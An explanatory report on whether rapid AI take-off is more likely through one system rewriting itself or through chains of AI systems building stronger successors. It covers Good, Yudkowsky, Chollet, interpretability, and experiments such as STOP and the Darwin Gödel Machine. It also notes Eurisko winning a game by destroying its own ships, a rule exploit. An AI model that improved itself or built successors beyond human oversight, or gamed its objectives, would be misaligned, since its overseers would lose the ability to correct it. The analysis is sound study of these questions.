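# Recursive self-improvement or a chain of successors: which is the more credible path to rapid AI take-off?

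## What are the two paths?

Take-off is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It could last weeks or decades, and progress might be steady or might start slowly and keep speeding up. Most accounts of a fast take-off rely on a feedback loop. AI research is intellectual work, so a capable enough AI can do it and produce a better AI, which can do the work better still.

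People have pictured this loop in two ways. In single-system self-improvement, one AI system rewrites its own program. It finds something to improve, makes the change, and uses whatever ability it gained to look for the next change. In a successor chain, many AI systems, each about as good at research as a skilled person, work together to design and train a somewhat stronger system. Copies of that system then take over the work and build the next one.

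The successor chain starts with human-level AI, meaning AI about as good as skilled people at the relevant work, which here is mainly AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define a stricter version, "R&D automatability", as AI's ability to make technological improvements on its own that at least equal those of human researchers, at equal cost. The cost condition matters because an AI that matched a good researcher but cost a hundred times as much to run would add little to the research a laboratory could afford. AI could meet this definition while people still did the research, since regulation or slow adoption might keep them in the job.

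### Good's argument

Both paths owe something to the mathematician I. J. Good. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes the 1965 passage that most later writers start from. In it, Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines". Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

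Those words fit a successor chain at least as well as they fit a system that rewrites itself. The passage describes a machine that designs machines, and it doesn't require any of them to alter its own workings. Good also predicted in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that "Later machines will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines". Ord spells out the repetition that Good left implicit: AI₁ creates AI₂, which creates AI₃, and so on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise interprets Good as describing feedback in technological development, which need not involve one program editing its own code.

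Good's earlier papers point the same way. In Good (1959), the explosion begins when people use a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, to design a better one. Good thought an artificial brain would probably not be really useful until it was near some critical size. The world would then pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. Good concluded that simulating intelligence on ordinary computers was important because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

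Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. He suggested self-improvement as a workaround in case a selfish machine did not wish to replace itself with a better one. Its owners could let it improve itself instead, "for example, by becoming larger". Good also expected machines to communicate so closely that it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several".

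Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave a clearer picture of self-rewriting in September 1966, in words that appear in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. Minsky thought that a program could improve itself substantially only if it had some understanding of its own problem-solving process and some ability to recognize an improvement. With a model of its own workings, it could apply its problem-solving power to itself, and "a rapid evolutionary process" would begin. Programs of the time could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. In Good's 1965 passage, by contrast, the machine has to be good at designing machines but need not understand itself in particular.

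Good's "unquestionably" is too strong for either path. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input limits the loop. Good showed that a loop would exist, but not that it would speed up. However, his 1965 definition is stricter than the argument requires. It describes a machine that surpasses us in every intellectual activity, but the argument depends only on the machine's ability to design other machines. A system that was excellent at AI research and mediocre at everything else could start the loop, so a successor chain can plausibly begin at human level, well short of ultraintelligence.

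### What "recursive self-improvement" means

Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with popularizing, and perhaps coining, the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in the 2000s. Yudkowsky was writing about "seed AI", a system designed to understand and rewrite itself. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky meant improvement that expands the system's capacity to improve, rather than improvement at some task.

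The term "recursive self-improvement" has since taken on several meanings. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reported, the company's Sébastien Bubeck spoke of a "recursive self-improvement loop" in which the previous model helps to generate training data for the next. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term to AI that helps speed up AI research and development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by the company's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, sets a much higher bar, requiring a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Favaro and Clark write that nobody has reached that point yet. Their definition also uses "self" rather loosely, since the system builds a successor rather than modifying itself.

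Ord deliberately uses RSI very broadly. The term covers cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where AI does all of it, whether the AI improves its own files or builds an entirely new system. It even includes loops that quickly stop producing gains. Cunningham and colleagues keep RSI in their title but find the usage so inconsistent that they base their analysis on "self-sustaining acceleration" instead, in which AI is enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor and training compute. They observe that if RSI means a technology contributing to its own improvement, almost any technology in human history might qualify.

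Researchers who build self-improving systems often apply another test, which has nothing to do with how much humans contribute. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Here X is whatever changes, Φ is the feedback that guides the change, and I is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies changes. The subscript k counts versions. A laboratory can repeat this process with the same I and get a better X each time. Liu and colleagues stress that such repeated improvement does not necessarily raise the ability to produce further improvements. For that ability to rise, the improver must get better too. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) states the test as whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next one.

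This test does not separate the two paths. A program that rewrites its own code can fail it if the rewrites make the program better at its tasks but no better at rewriting. A successor chain can pass it without any system modifying itself, because the improver is the whole team that builds the next model, and each new model becomes part of that team. The label "RSI" in a paper does not show whether a system modifies itself, either. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind RSI claims, had to record separately whether each loop changed the system that ran it or some other target.

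From here on, RSI means the loop in which AI helps to make better AI, a broad sense close to Ord's. Both paths are RSI in this sense, so news that RSI has begun is not evidence for one over the other. "Intelligence explosion" is used in its looser sense, to mean a rapid and accelerating rise in AI capability driven by AI's contribution to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues use the phrase only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

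### How a present-day model is made

What it would mean for an AI to change itself or build another depends on what an AI is made of. A present-day model is a neural network whose behavior depends on a huge collection of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers, and nobody writes them by hand the way a programmer writes code.

Developers first collect data, largely text and computer code, and choose the network's size and structure. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. Post-training then adjusts the weights further. One method, supervised fine-tuning, uses examples of good answers. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*,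 Salvaggio (2026) credits recent gains in coding and mathematics largely to a version of reinforcement learning that relies on answers a computer can check.

Developers put a scaffold around the finished model. This is ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and calls on it repeatedly until a task is done. Liu and colleagues call this the harness, and define an agent as a model plus a harness, working in some environment. An agent can therefore be improved in two places. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes changes to the model's weights as the slower loop and changes to the scaffold as the faster one. A system can rewrite its scaffold as it would any other program, but it generally has to run more training to change its weights usefully.

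Both paths depend on evaluation, because someone or something must decide whether a change helped. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) argues that every self-improvement loop assumes some signal can replace human judgment, and that the quality of that signal limits how far the loop can go. This applies whether a system is grading its own edits or a thousand agents are grading a new model.

Favaro and Clark divide the work of building a leading model into engineering (writing the code, running the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and how to interpret the results). The work also needs compute, the quantity of calculation available, for training the model, for the experiments that come before training, and for running any AI systems that help with the research. Better methods achieve more with the same compute. Cunningham and colleagues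 define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. One simple measure uses the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text. By that measure, algorithmic efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

### Two distinctions

The usual contrast between "an AI that improves itself" and "AIs that build better AIs" conflates two distinctions that can vary separately. One is whether the running system is changed or a new one is built. The other is how many systems do the work. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes existing methods that illustrate some of the combinations. In SEAL, a model generates the material that updates its own weights. In Recuris, a separate "meta-agent" revises the stored skills of the agent under improvement.

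| | One system does the work | More than one does the work |
|---|---|---|
| **The running system changes** | SEAL: a model updates its own weights | Recuris: a second agent revises the first one's stored skills |
| **A new system results** | Good's 1962 machine, asked to design a larger one | A company's AI agents together design and train its next model |

Single-system self-improvement is the top left cell, and the successor chain, in its usual form, is the bottom right. Arguments for one over the other often depend on only one of the two distinctions. For example, the advantage of having thousands of copies at work comes from their number, and it would be just as great if the copies were all revising a shared scaffold.

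Eric Drexler made both distinctions in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford. He argued that AI development consists of loosely coupled tasks, such as designing chips, building benchmarks and searching for better network structures, and that none of them requires a system that can do everything. Automated research could therefore produce self-transforming agents, but they would have no natural role in doing the research. Putting all of the research ability into one self-contained agent would add the difficulty of tight integration without improving performance.

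Some of Drexler's account has held up better than the rest. General-purpose models now do much of the work that Drexler assigned to specialized services, and at Anthropic one family of them writes most of the code. Drexler's later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* acknowledges this change, describing language models as general interfaces that code, use tools and help to train other models. But it describes many instances working within a larger research process, and still rejects the older image of a monolithic entity modifying itself toward superintelligence.

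It is not always obvious whether a model has improved itself or produced a successor. Suppose a model prepares training data and fine-tunes a copy of its own weights on it, and the copy turns out better. The old weights still exist and could keep running alongside the new ones. Drexler's 2019 report gives a sensible rule for software in general: "self modification" is a natural name for the process if the new version automatically replaces the old and it is convenient to regard the process as internal to the system. By that rule, a model whose fine-tuned copy replaces it and carries out the next round is a case of single-system self-improvement. A training run that produces new weights from scratch makes a successor, even if a single model planned the run.

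The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies itself, is harder to classify. Each attempted change is a self-edit, which belongs in the top row of the table. But the result joins an archive of versions only if it passes an evaluation, and later attempts can start from any of several earlier ones, so the archive as a whole looks more like a family of descendants.

The choice of label matters somewhat in practice, because ordinary fine-tuning keeps the size and structure of the original network, whereas a new training run can change both. A model that changes itself only by fine-tuning is limited to the design its makers chose.

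## Would an AI escape the limits humans meet when improving themselves?

People improve their thinking by studying, practicing, writing things down and building computers, and each of these makes later discoveries easier. Eliezer Yudkowsky's case for single-system self-improvement starts from the fact that people haven't redesigned the brain, which makes the discoveries. "We haven't rewritten the human brain," Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In his view, our brains are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago.

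### Yudkowsky's case for seed AI

Yudkowsky distinguishes weak from strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, the improver stays the same while the material it works on grows. Human culture is an example, because each generation inherits more knowledge but has roughly the same brain. Evolution is another, because it produced better brains over hundreds of millions of years but natural selection itself did not improve. In strong self-improvement, the improver gets better too. Yudkowsky knew of no natural process that worked this way, so he did not trust forecasts that extended the curves of human progress.

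He proposed seed AI as a way to achieve strong self-improvement, not as a shortcut to intelligence. In an early passage quoted in *Lossy self-improvement*, he wrote that seed AI is useful only when there is already "some degree of available intelligence to be utilized", and that true recursive self-improvement comes later still. Until then, human programmers would do nearly all the work.

Yudkowsky also thought an AI would be good at improving itself, because it could have a built-in sense for code, as we have for shapes and faces. Humans didn't evolve one because our ancestors never had to program. *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares a person writing code to someone without a visual cortex trying to paint a picture, who can manage it only pixel by pixel.

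His clearest illustration compares two programming tasks. If someone asks a capable AI to write a chess program, the AI uses what it knows about chess and programming, and the result is a new chess program and an unchanged AI. Someone might instead ask for a better algorithm than X for storing, associating and retrieving memories, where X happens to be the one the AI's own memory uses. The AI can approach this task the same way, but if it succeeds, it can install the new algorithm, X+1, in itself. It then has a better memory for its next problem, which might be the search for X+2.

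The example assumes that X is a separable piece of code with a known job, and that the AI can spot an improvement its programmers missed. It also assumes some measure of "better", since a new algorithm might store more but retrieve it more slowly. Yudkowsky's answer to the measurement problem was that a well-designed AI would know what each of its parts was for and which other parts relied on it. He conceded that without this insight, the AI would find it harder to rewrite itself, and human programmers would probably dominate its development. This concession matters a lot for present-day systems, as the discussion of weights below explains.

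Yudkowsky thought the loop could work without an AI that edits itself. In a short 2007 talk, his first example of an intelligence explosion was people with brain-computer interfaces who design better interfaces for the next generation, though he called an AI rewriting its own source code the "purest case."

### Chain reactions and "exactly right" returns

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the first nuclear reactor to show how such a loop could suddenly take off. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above one, and dies away if k is below one.

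In Chicago on December 2, 1942, Enrico Fermi's team slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. After each pull but the last, the neutron level rose and then leveled off. The last pull, twelve inches, brought k to 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

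For AI, the equivalent of k is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky describes three cases. In a "fizzle", k is below one and progress runs out. In a "combustion", k is slightly above one and growth is steady, much like that of the world economy. In an "explosion", k is far above one and the gains come back quickly. The comparison helps explain how a small change in conditions could have a huge effect, but it is no evidence about what k would be for AI. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he intends no argument by analogy. He also asks about k both for a single AI and for "a global population of AIs", so the reactor comparison fits a successor chain as well as it fits a seed AI.

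*Hard Takeoff* makes a stronger claim, that a gentle take-off is unlikely. It compares two investors. One spends the interest on a bond every year, so total earnings grow in a straight line, y = mt, where m is the yearly interest and t is time. The other reinvests the interest, so earnings grow in proportion to what has already accumulated. Then dy/dt = my, which gives exponential growth, y = eᵐᵗ. An AI that improves itself would reinvest through a chain of such relationships. Yudkowsky expected it either to peter out or to go "FOOM", his word for an extremely fast rise in ability. Anything in between would require an "exactly right law of diminishing returns".

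The mathematics does not make the target nearly so small. Suppose capability y starts at 1 and grows according to

dy/dt = yᵖ

where p measures how strongly capability speeds up further improvement. After ten units of time, y is 36 if p is 0.5, about 1,000 if p is 0.9, and about 22,000 if p is 1. If p is 1.5, y goes to infinity after only two units. Growth never stops for any p between zero and one, and it never explodes either, so a wide range of diminishing returns gives something between a flatline and a FOOM.

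A more defensible version of the claim, suggested by Yudkowsky's reply to a commenter on *Hard Takeoff*, is that nothing about the steps in an AI's improvement requires them to take months or years. Progress would therefore probably look either hopelessly slow or overwhelmingly fast to us. The commenter sensibly answered that people do the improving at first, and that AI depends for a while on a human economy for its chips and buildings, so the process at least starts on a human timescale.

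*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* describes another way an AI could improve greatly without an explosion. It proposes that returns diminish logarithmically at each level at which an AI can improve, from hardware to learning to the main algorithm. But gains on some 30 sublevels could multiply. For example, thirty gains of 20% each would produce a more than 200-fold improvement, even if none of them made the next one easier to find. The actual size of the returns has to be measured, which this report discusses later.

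### The argument from human self-improvement

Against all this stands a simple argument from experience:

1. Humans are generally intelligent.
2. They have strong reasons to become more intelligent, and many have tried.
3. They have managed very little.
4. A human-level AI would be no better placed to improve itself than a human is.
5. So a human-level AI would manage very little.

*AI self-improvement is possible* tries to rebut the argument that a self-improving AI would meet the same limits as humans, and credits a version of it to the economist Robin Hanson. In that version, neither people nor institutions have become ultra-intelligent by improving themselves, so intelligence applied to itself must have diminishing returns, and a self-improving AI would level off somewhere near our own level.

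It is hard to dispute that humans are generally intelligent or that they want to be smarter. Students, parents and employers spend enormous sums trying to make people smarter. The claims that still need checking are that people have had little success and that an AI would be in the same position.

### What people have managed

The best-supported way to raise intelligence is to go to school. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets with more than 600,000 participants. It used studies that could separate the effect of schooling from the tendency of brighter children to stay in school longer, such as studies of laws that raised the school-leaving age. An extra year of education raised IQ by roughly 1 to 5 points, depending on the type of study. This is a useful gain, since the standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, but it takes a year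 of full-time work. It is also unclear whether the gain reflects better general reasoning or a collection of more specific skills.

Brain training is meant to improve the underlying machinery more directly. People practice a demanding memory task for weeks, hoping to improve their reasoning in general. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala et al., 2019) pooled the results of earlier meta-analyses covering memory training, video games, music and chess. Memory training improved performance on similar memory tasks. After the researchers corrected for placebo effects and for journals' preference for positive results, the average effect on more distant abilities, such as reasoning, was zero.

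Stimulants do slightly better, but their effect wears off with the drug. *How Effective Are Pharmaceuticals for Cognitive Enhancement in Healthy Adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) examined how healthy people perform on cognitive tests while a drug is active. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations overall and modafinil by 0.12, while d-amphetamine had no detectable effect. On an IQ scale, 0.21 standard deviations would be about three points, though most of these tests measured memory and attention rather than IQ.

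People have improved themselves only a little, and their largest gain comes from acquiring knowledge and skills. None of these methods shows any sign of making further improvement easier. For example, a researcher who scores three points higher on methylphenidate is not noticeably closer to inventing a better drug.

*AI self-improvement is possible* replies that people do improve themselves enormously, but as children. Humans take longer to grow up than other animals, which is a serious evolutionary disadvantage. Body size does not explain the delay, since horses are larger and reach full size sooner. Children also take longer than other young animals to learn to walk, yet human reaction times are about the same as those of similar-sized animals, which suggests that the brain circuits for basic movement are no deeper. The essay's explanation is that childhood gives some parts of the brain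 time to build and adjust other parts. If so, intelligence below the adult human level can raise itself to that level, and an AI could do the same far more quickly.

The evidence for this suggestion is thin. A commenter on *AI self-improvement is possible* offered a more mundane explanation: a baby with a much more developed brain would not fit through the birth canal, so much of the brain's growth has to happen after birth. Even if the essay is right, childhood development follows a program that evolution supplied, and it ends without the child redesigning how it learns.

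A better reason not to read too much into the human failures is that evolution has had far longer to tune the brain than developers have had to tune AI. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) ask why, if a simple change to the brain would make us better off, evolution didn't make it long ago. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. Sometimes there is a good answer, such as that the change would have used energy our ancestors could not spare. But in general we should expect simple changes to the brain to achieve little. AI developers have been tuning large language models for less than a decade. They have presumably made the easiest improvements too, but there is much less reason to think that the models are near the limit of what small changes can do.

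### How an AI's position differs

On most points of comparison, an AI would be better placed than a human to improve itself, though some of the differences matter more than others.

People have far less access to the workings of a brain than to those of a neural network. Neuroscientists can record only a tiny fraction of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons at a time, and they cannot set the strength of a chosen connection. Anyone who has a neural network's files can read every weight, record every intermediate result and change any number, and an AI with those files could do the same. The network's developers also have all the data, the training program and the settings used to make it. We have no equivalent for a brain, and even if we did, we could not rerun human evolution with one detail changed.

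Even if editing code is much easier than brain surgery, an AI may not find it easy to improve itself. Ordinary code is easy to edit because people wrote it in languages designed for people to read, and because most programs are far simpler than the minds of the programmers who edit them. A human-level AI trying to understand a trained neural network would have neither advantage, least of all if the network were the AI itself.

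**Copying.** It takes about twenty years to raise and educate a person, and no two people turn out the same. Copying a model takes as long as copying a large file, and the copy has all of the original's skills. If one copy finds an improvement, the others can adopt it straight away. Copying multiplies the number of researchers, which helps either path, but it doesn't make any individual system smarter.

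The biggest practical advantage is probably that researchers can experiment on copies of an AI without risking damage to anyone's brain. Human subjects differ so much that researchers need large samples to detect a small effect. With an AI, a researcher can make two identical copies, change one thing in one of them, and run both on the same ten thousand tasks. A 1% improvement may be undetectable in a human trial but easy to see in this comparison, and a hundred such improvements would multiply to a factor of 2.7.

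The method depends on tests that measure the right thing. Yampolskiy (2015), a survey of self-improving software and its limits, discusses how hard it can be for a system to tell whether a change to itself is an improvement. Judgment about which research to pursue is much harder to score than answers to mathematics problems. Der Spiegel (2026) reports a warning that the loop may stop after its first round if an AI cannot tell whether what it has developed is any good. This limit applies to both recursive self-improvement and a chain of successors.

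An AI's developers can save the old version and go back to it, so it is reasonable for them to try drastic changes even though most will fail. Surgeons can't restore a brain to its earlier state, which is one reason researchers are so cautious about experimenting on healthy brains. But a saved copy helps only if someone notices the damage. If a change improves coding but makes the system worse at something nobody tests, the developers will have no reason to restore the old version.

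**Speed.** A signal takes about half a millisecond to cross a synapse, and according to *AI self-improvement is possible*, a transistor can switch more than ten million times faster. That ratio greatly exaggerates the difference in thinking speed, because a large model needs billions of operations to produce one word. The more relevant difference is how long it takes to learn whether a change worked. An education reform may need a decade to show results, and a genetic change to the brain would need a generation. Many experiments on AI models take hours or days, although a full training run takes much longer.

 

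Together, these differences are large enough to defeat the argument. But they mostly improve an AI's ability to make many variants and keep the best. To rewrite itself by insight, as in Yudkowsky's memory example, an AI also needs understanding, which full access to its weights does not provide.

### The opacity of weights

In Yudkowsky's memory example, the AI can find, understand and replace an algorithm X. A language model has no such easily separated algorithm, because training spreads its knowledge over billions of weights, and the same weights take part in many unrelated tasks. If the model printed out its weights, the result would be a huge list of numbers with no labels to show what any of them did.

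People saw this problem early. LessWrong's wiki page *recursive self improvement* notes that systems not designed to improve themselves, "such as neural networks", would have a harder time doing so. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* described well where AI development has ended up, predicting that a working AI would consist of a fairly small program, which people would already have optimized well, and a vast number of learned coefficients that the AI could not easily reorganize. Such an AI could still build a better next generation, the commenter added, "But 'self' part might not work."

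Interpretability research, which studies how networks produce their answers, gives some idea of how much of a network's inner workings anyone can read. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the steps by which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at its outputs. They replaced parts of the model with more readable components and mapped how these influenced one another. The method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it explained only part of what the model was doing.

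In one of the researchers' examples, the model could add two numbers but couldn't report how it had done so. When it added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from human writing.

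Models have some access to their own states. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a running model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. This access is unreliable, and it concerns what the model is processing at the moment rather than how its weights produce its abilities.

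Researchers have also edited weights directly. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) found where a model stored certain facts and changed them. A small, calculated adjustment to one layer could make the model treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome. But in *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made many edits in sequence, and the model gradually lost earlier edits and other abilities before its performance collapsed. Changing a fact is also much easier than making a model reason better, because the researcher knows in advance what the new fact should be.

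These results date from 2022 to 2025, and better tools could improve on them, perhaps with AI systems doing much of the work. But an AI studying its own weights would need much the same tools and experiments as an outside researcher who had a copy of them, and it could just as easily study a different model.

Opacity is less of an obstacle than it might seem, because training improves weights by trial and measurement, without anyone having to understand them. An AI could prepare new data or tasks and train itself further without knowing what any single weight did, and it could also rewrite its scaffold. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* separates "hard" RSI, in which an AI modifies itself, from "easy" RSI, in which it builds a successor, and suggests that the hard kind may be impossible with neural networks. That goes too far, since further training and scaffold edits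 are both self-modification. A narrower kind does look out of reach with present methods, in which an AI reads its own weights, sees what is wrong and writes in something better.

### Chollet's argument about civilizations

In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, observed that billions of human brains have lived and none, working alone, has designed an intelligence greater than itself. If a single brain could do it, he argued, one would have by now. He thought civilization might eventually manage it, because it accumulates knowledge and tools over thousands of years. He argued that most of what we call human intelligence is in language, books, institutions and machines rather than in individual brains. He concluded that a superhuman AI, itself the product of a civilization, would be no more able than a human to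 design an intelligence greater than its own.

Yudkowsky responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published on December 6, 2017, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he works for. He granted, for the sake of argument, that human brains can build an AI only in large groups, over a long time and with many tools. But he argued that this is a fact about brains of a certain size running a certain kind of software, which evolution never adapted to the task. An AI with more hardware, greater speed and a better aptitude for programming might need far less help. He gave the example of the program AlphaGo Zero, which played Go against itself for three days and surpassed the understanding that human players had built up over many centuries.

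The reply refutes Chollet's general principle by showing that a civilization's best effort at a task does not limit what one system can achieve. But Go is a very favorable example. Each game ends with an exact result and costs almost nothing to play, whereas an experiment on a large AI model can be expensive and its result hard to interpret. AlphaGo Zero also got better at Go without getting better at designing Go programs. In Liu and colleagues' terms, its improver stayed the same, so its success provides little evidence about whether a system could outdo a civilization at redesigning itself.

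Chollet's premise is more useful than his conclusion. If designing a greater intelligence takes a large population, a shared body of knowledge and good tools, as he argues, then a lone program rewriting itself in isolation would struggle. A successor chain would have much less difficulty, because thousands of copies could share notes, use the same software as human researchers and build on everything people have published about AI.

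Chollet also objected that science already improves itself yet progresses at a fairly steady rate, because problems get harder as quickly as resources grow. A forum post about his essay, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, restates the objection in terms of levels, where going from level n to n+1 may take relatively more intelligence than going from n−1 to n. If that is true, it would slow both recursive self-improvement and a chain of successors.

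### What the human record counts against

For humans, changing one's own brain and building a machine that thinks are separate projects with very different results, but the argument from human self-improvement treats them as one activity. A year of schooling raises IQ by a few points. Meanwhile, people have built machines that beat every human at chess and Go, and language models whose training has become far more efficient since 2019. They didn't have to become more intelligent to do this, and they had only a sketchy understanding of how their models work inside.

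Suppose a human-level AI is no better placed than a human. It would then be about as bad as we are at redesigning its own mind by insight, but about as good as we are at designing and training new models, which people already do successfully. The assumption therefore counts against a seed AI but supports the first step of a successor chain.

An AI that couldn't edit itself could still bring about a fast take-off if it could write a better AI. As another commenter on *Hard Takeoff* objected in 2008, there is nothing magic about "self", so it makes no difference whether the AI calls the new code itself. That is right about what the AI can achieve, but self-editing and building a successor can require different things at each step. A system that has to train its improved version needs data, compute and time for every round, as well as a way to test the result. Yudkowsky's seed AI could skip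 most of that because it would understand its own code well enough to know what to change.

The human record also doesn't show whether a single human-level AI could build a successor unaided, because no single person has ever built a leading model. Building one takes a large organization with a lot of computing hardware, and a human-level AI would presumably need something similar. Copying the AI would easily supply the staff, but not the hardware.

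## What has happened when AI systems were set to modify themselves?

Since the 1970s, researchers have been building programs that modify themselves. Most of these programs got better at something, but none has yet shown improvement that keeps speeding up. In most of the recent experiments, both the test and the underlying model stayed fixed.

### Early attempts

Douglas Lenat began work on Eurisko in 1976. The program was a collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding promising ideas, including some for using and changing the heuristics themselves. By Lenat's account, it produced nothing good for the first five years. He then rebuilt it in a language that made heuristics much easier to create and modify, and it did surprisingly well in several fields, including chip design.

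Eurisko is best known for winning the 1981 US championship of a space-battle game with a fleet of 96 ships, many of them stationary and lightly armored. The organizers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 after discovering that it could destroy its own ships. These wins are not evidence that Eurisko was getting better at revising its heuristics. Lenat's switch to a new language made the biggest difference. He also had to encode knowledge for the program, and his frustration with that work led him to start Cyc, a very large knowledge base.

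Eurisko could adopt a new heuristic without any guarantee that it was good. A Gödel machine would accept no change to itself without a mathematical proof that the change helps. In the design that Schmidhuber (2003) set out in *Gödel Machines*, the machine's program has a part that acts in the world and a part that searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards, whatever is known about the environment, and the program itself. It produces candidate rewrites, each with an attempted proof. The goal is to maximize expected future reward,

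u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

where r is the reward at each step, t is the present and T is the end of the machine's life. The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving that switching now gives a higher u than leaving the program alone. Leaving it alone includes continuing to search, so the proof has to show that the rewrite beats waiting for a better one. The rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

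Such proofs are rarely available. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would have to pass over some real improvements. In practice, a bigger problem is that nobody can write down the axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool for running tests to a coding agent. Whether even this plausible improvement helps depends on the task and on how the model inside the agent was trained, and no one has a theory from which to prove the answer.

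Schmidhuber argued that these limits should not worry us, because if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either." But people often make progress without proofs, by trying things and measuring the results, and later self-modifying systems have mostly done the same.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, used a language model to supply the ideas. Their system starts with an "improver", a short program that asks the model for better versions of some piece of code, scores each version and returns the best. They then gave the improver its own code to improve:

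Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here, I is the improver, t is the round number, and L is the language model, which never changes. The function û scores an improver by the average quality of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks. With GPT-4 as the model, the first improver scored about 61% on a puzzle about finding a hidden pattern in noisy data, and the average score rose over the first few rounds. One improved version also did better than the original on five tasks it had not seen. It scored 75% on one of them, a standard logic problem, compared with 21% for the original, but gained under two points on another.

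With a weaker model, GPT-3.5, the average score fell, and only 12% of runs produced a gain of at least 3%. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable changes but implemented them badly, which left the improver worse at making the next change. Zelikman and colleagues don't regard even the GPT-4 version as full recursive self-improvement, because the model itself stays the same.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

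The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with benchmark scores. In the main experiment, it begins with one coding agent, made of a frozen model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a simple Python scaffold. The scaffold has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. The agent can edit any of this code. Its benchmark is SWE-bench, a set of real software problems with hidden tests that check whether a fix works. One cycle goes as follows:

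1. A fixed program picks a parent from the archive of agents. It favors high scores and agents with few offspring.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and its log from a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes this up as a programming task.
3. The parent carries out the task on its own codebase, which produces a child. In one case, the new code allowed the file tool to replace a chosen piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file.
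4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt a further 140.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's. Otherwise the system discards it.

The rule for choosing parents gives each agent a weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the agent's score, from 0 to 1, and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to pick it, although it is the weaker agent.

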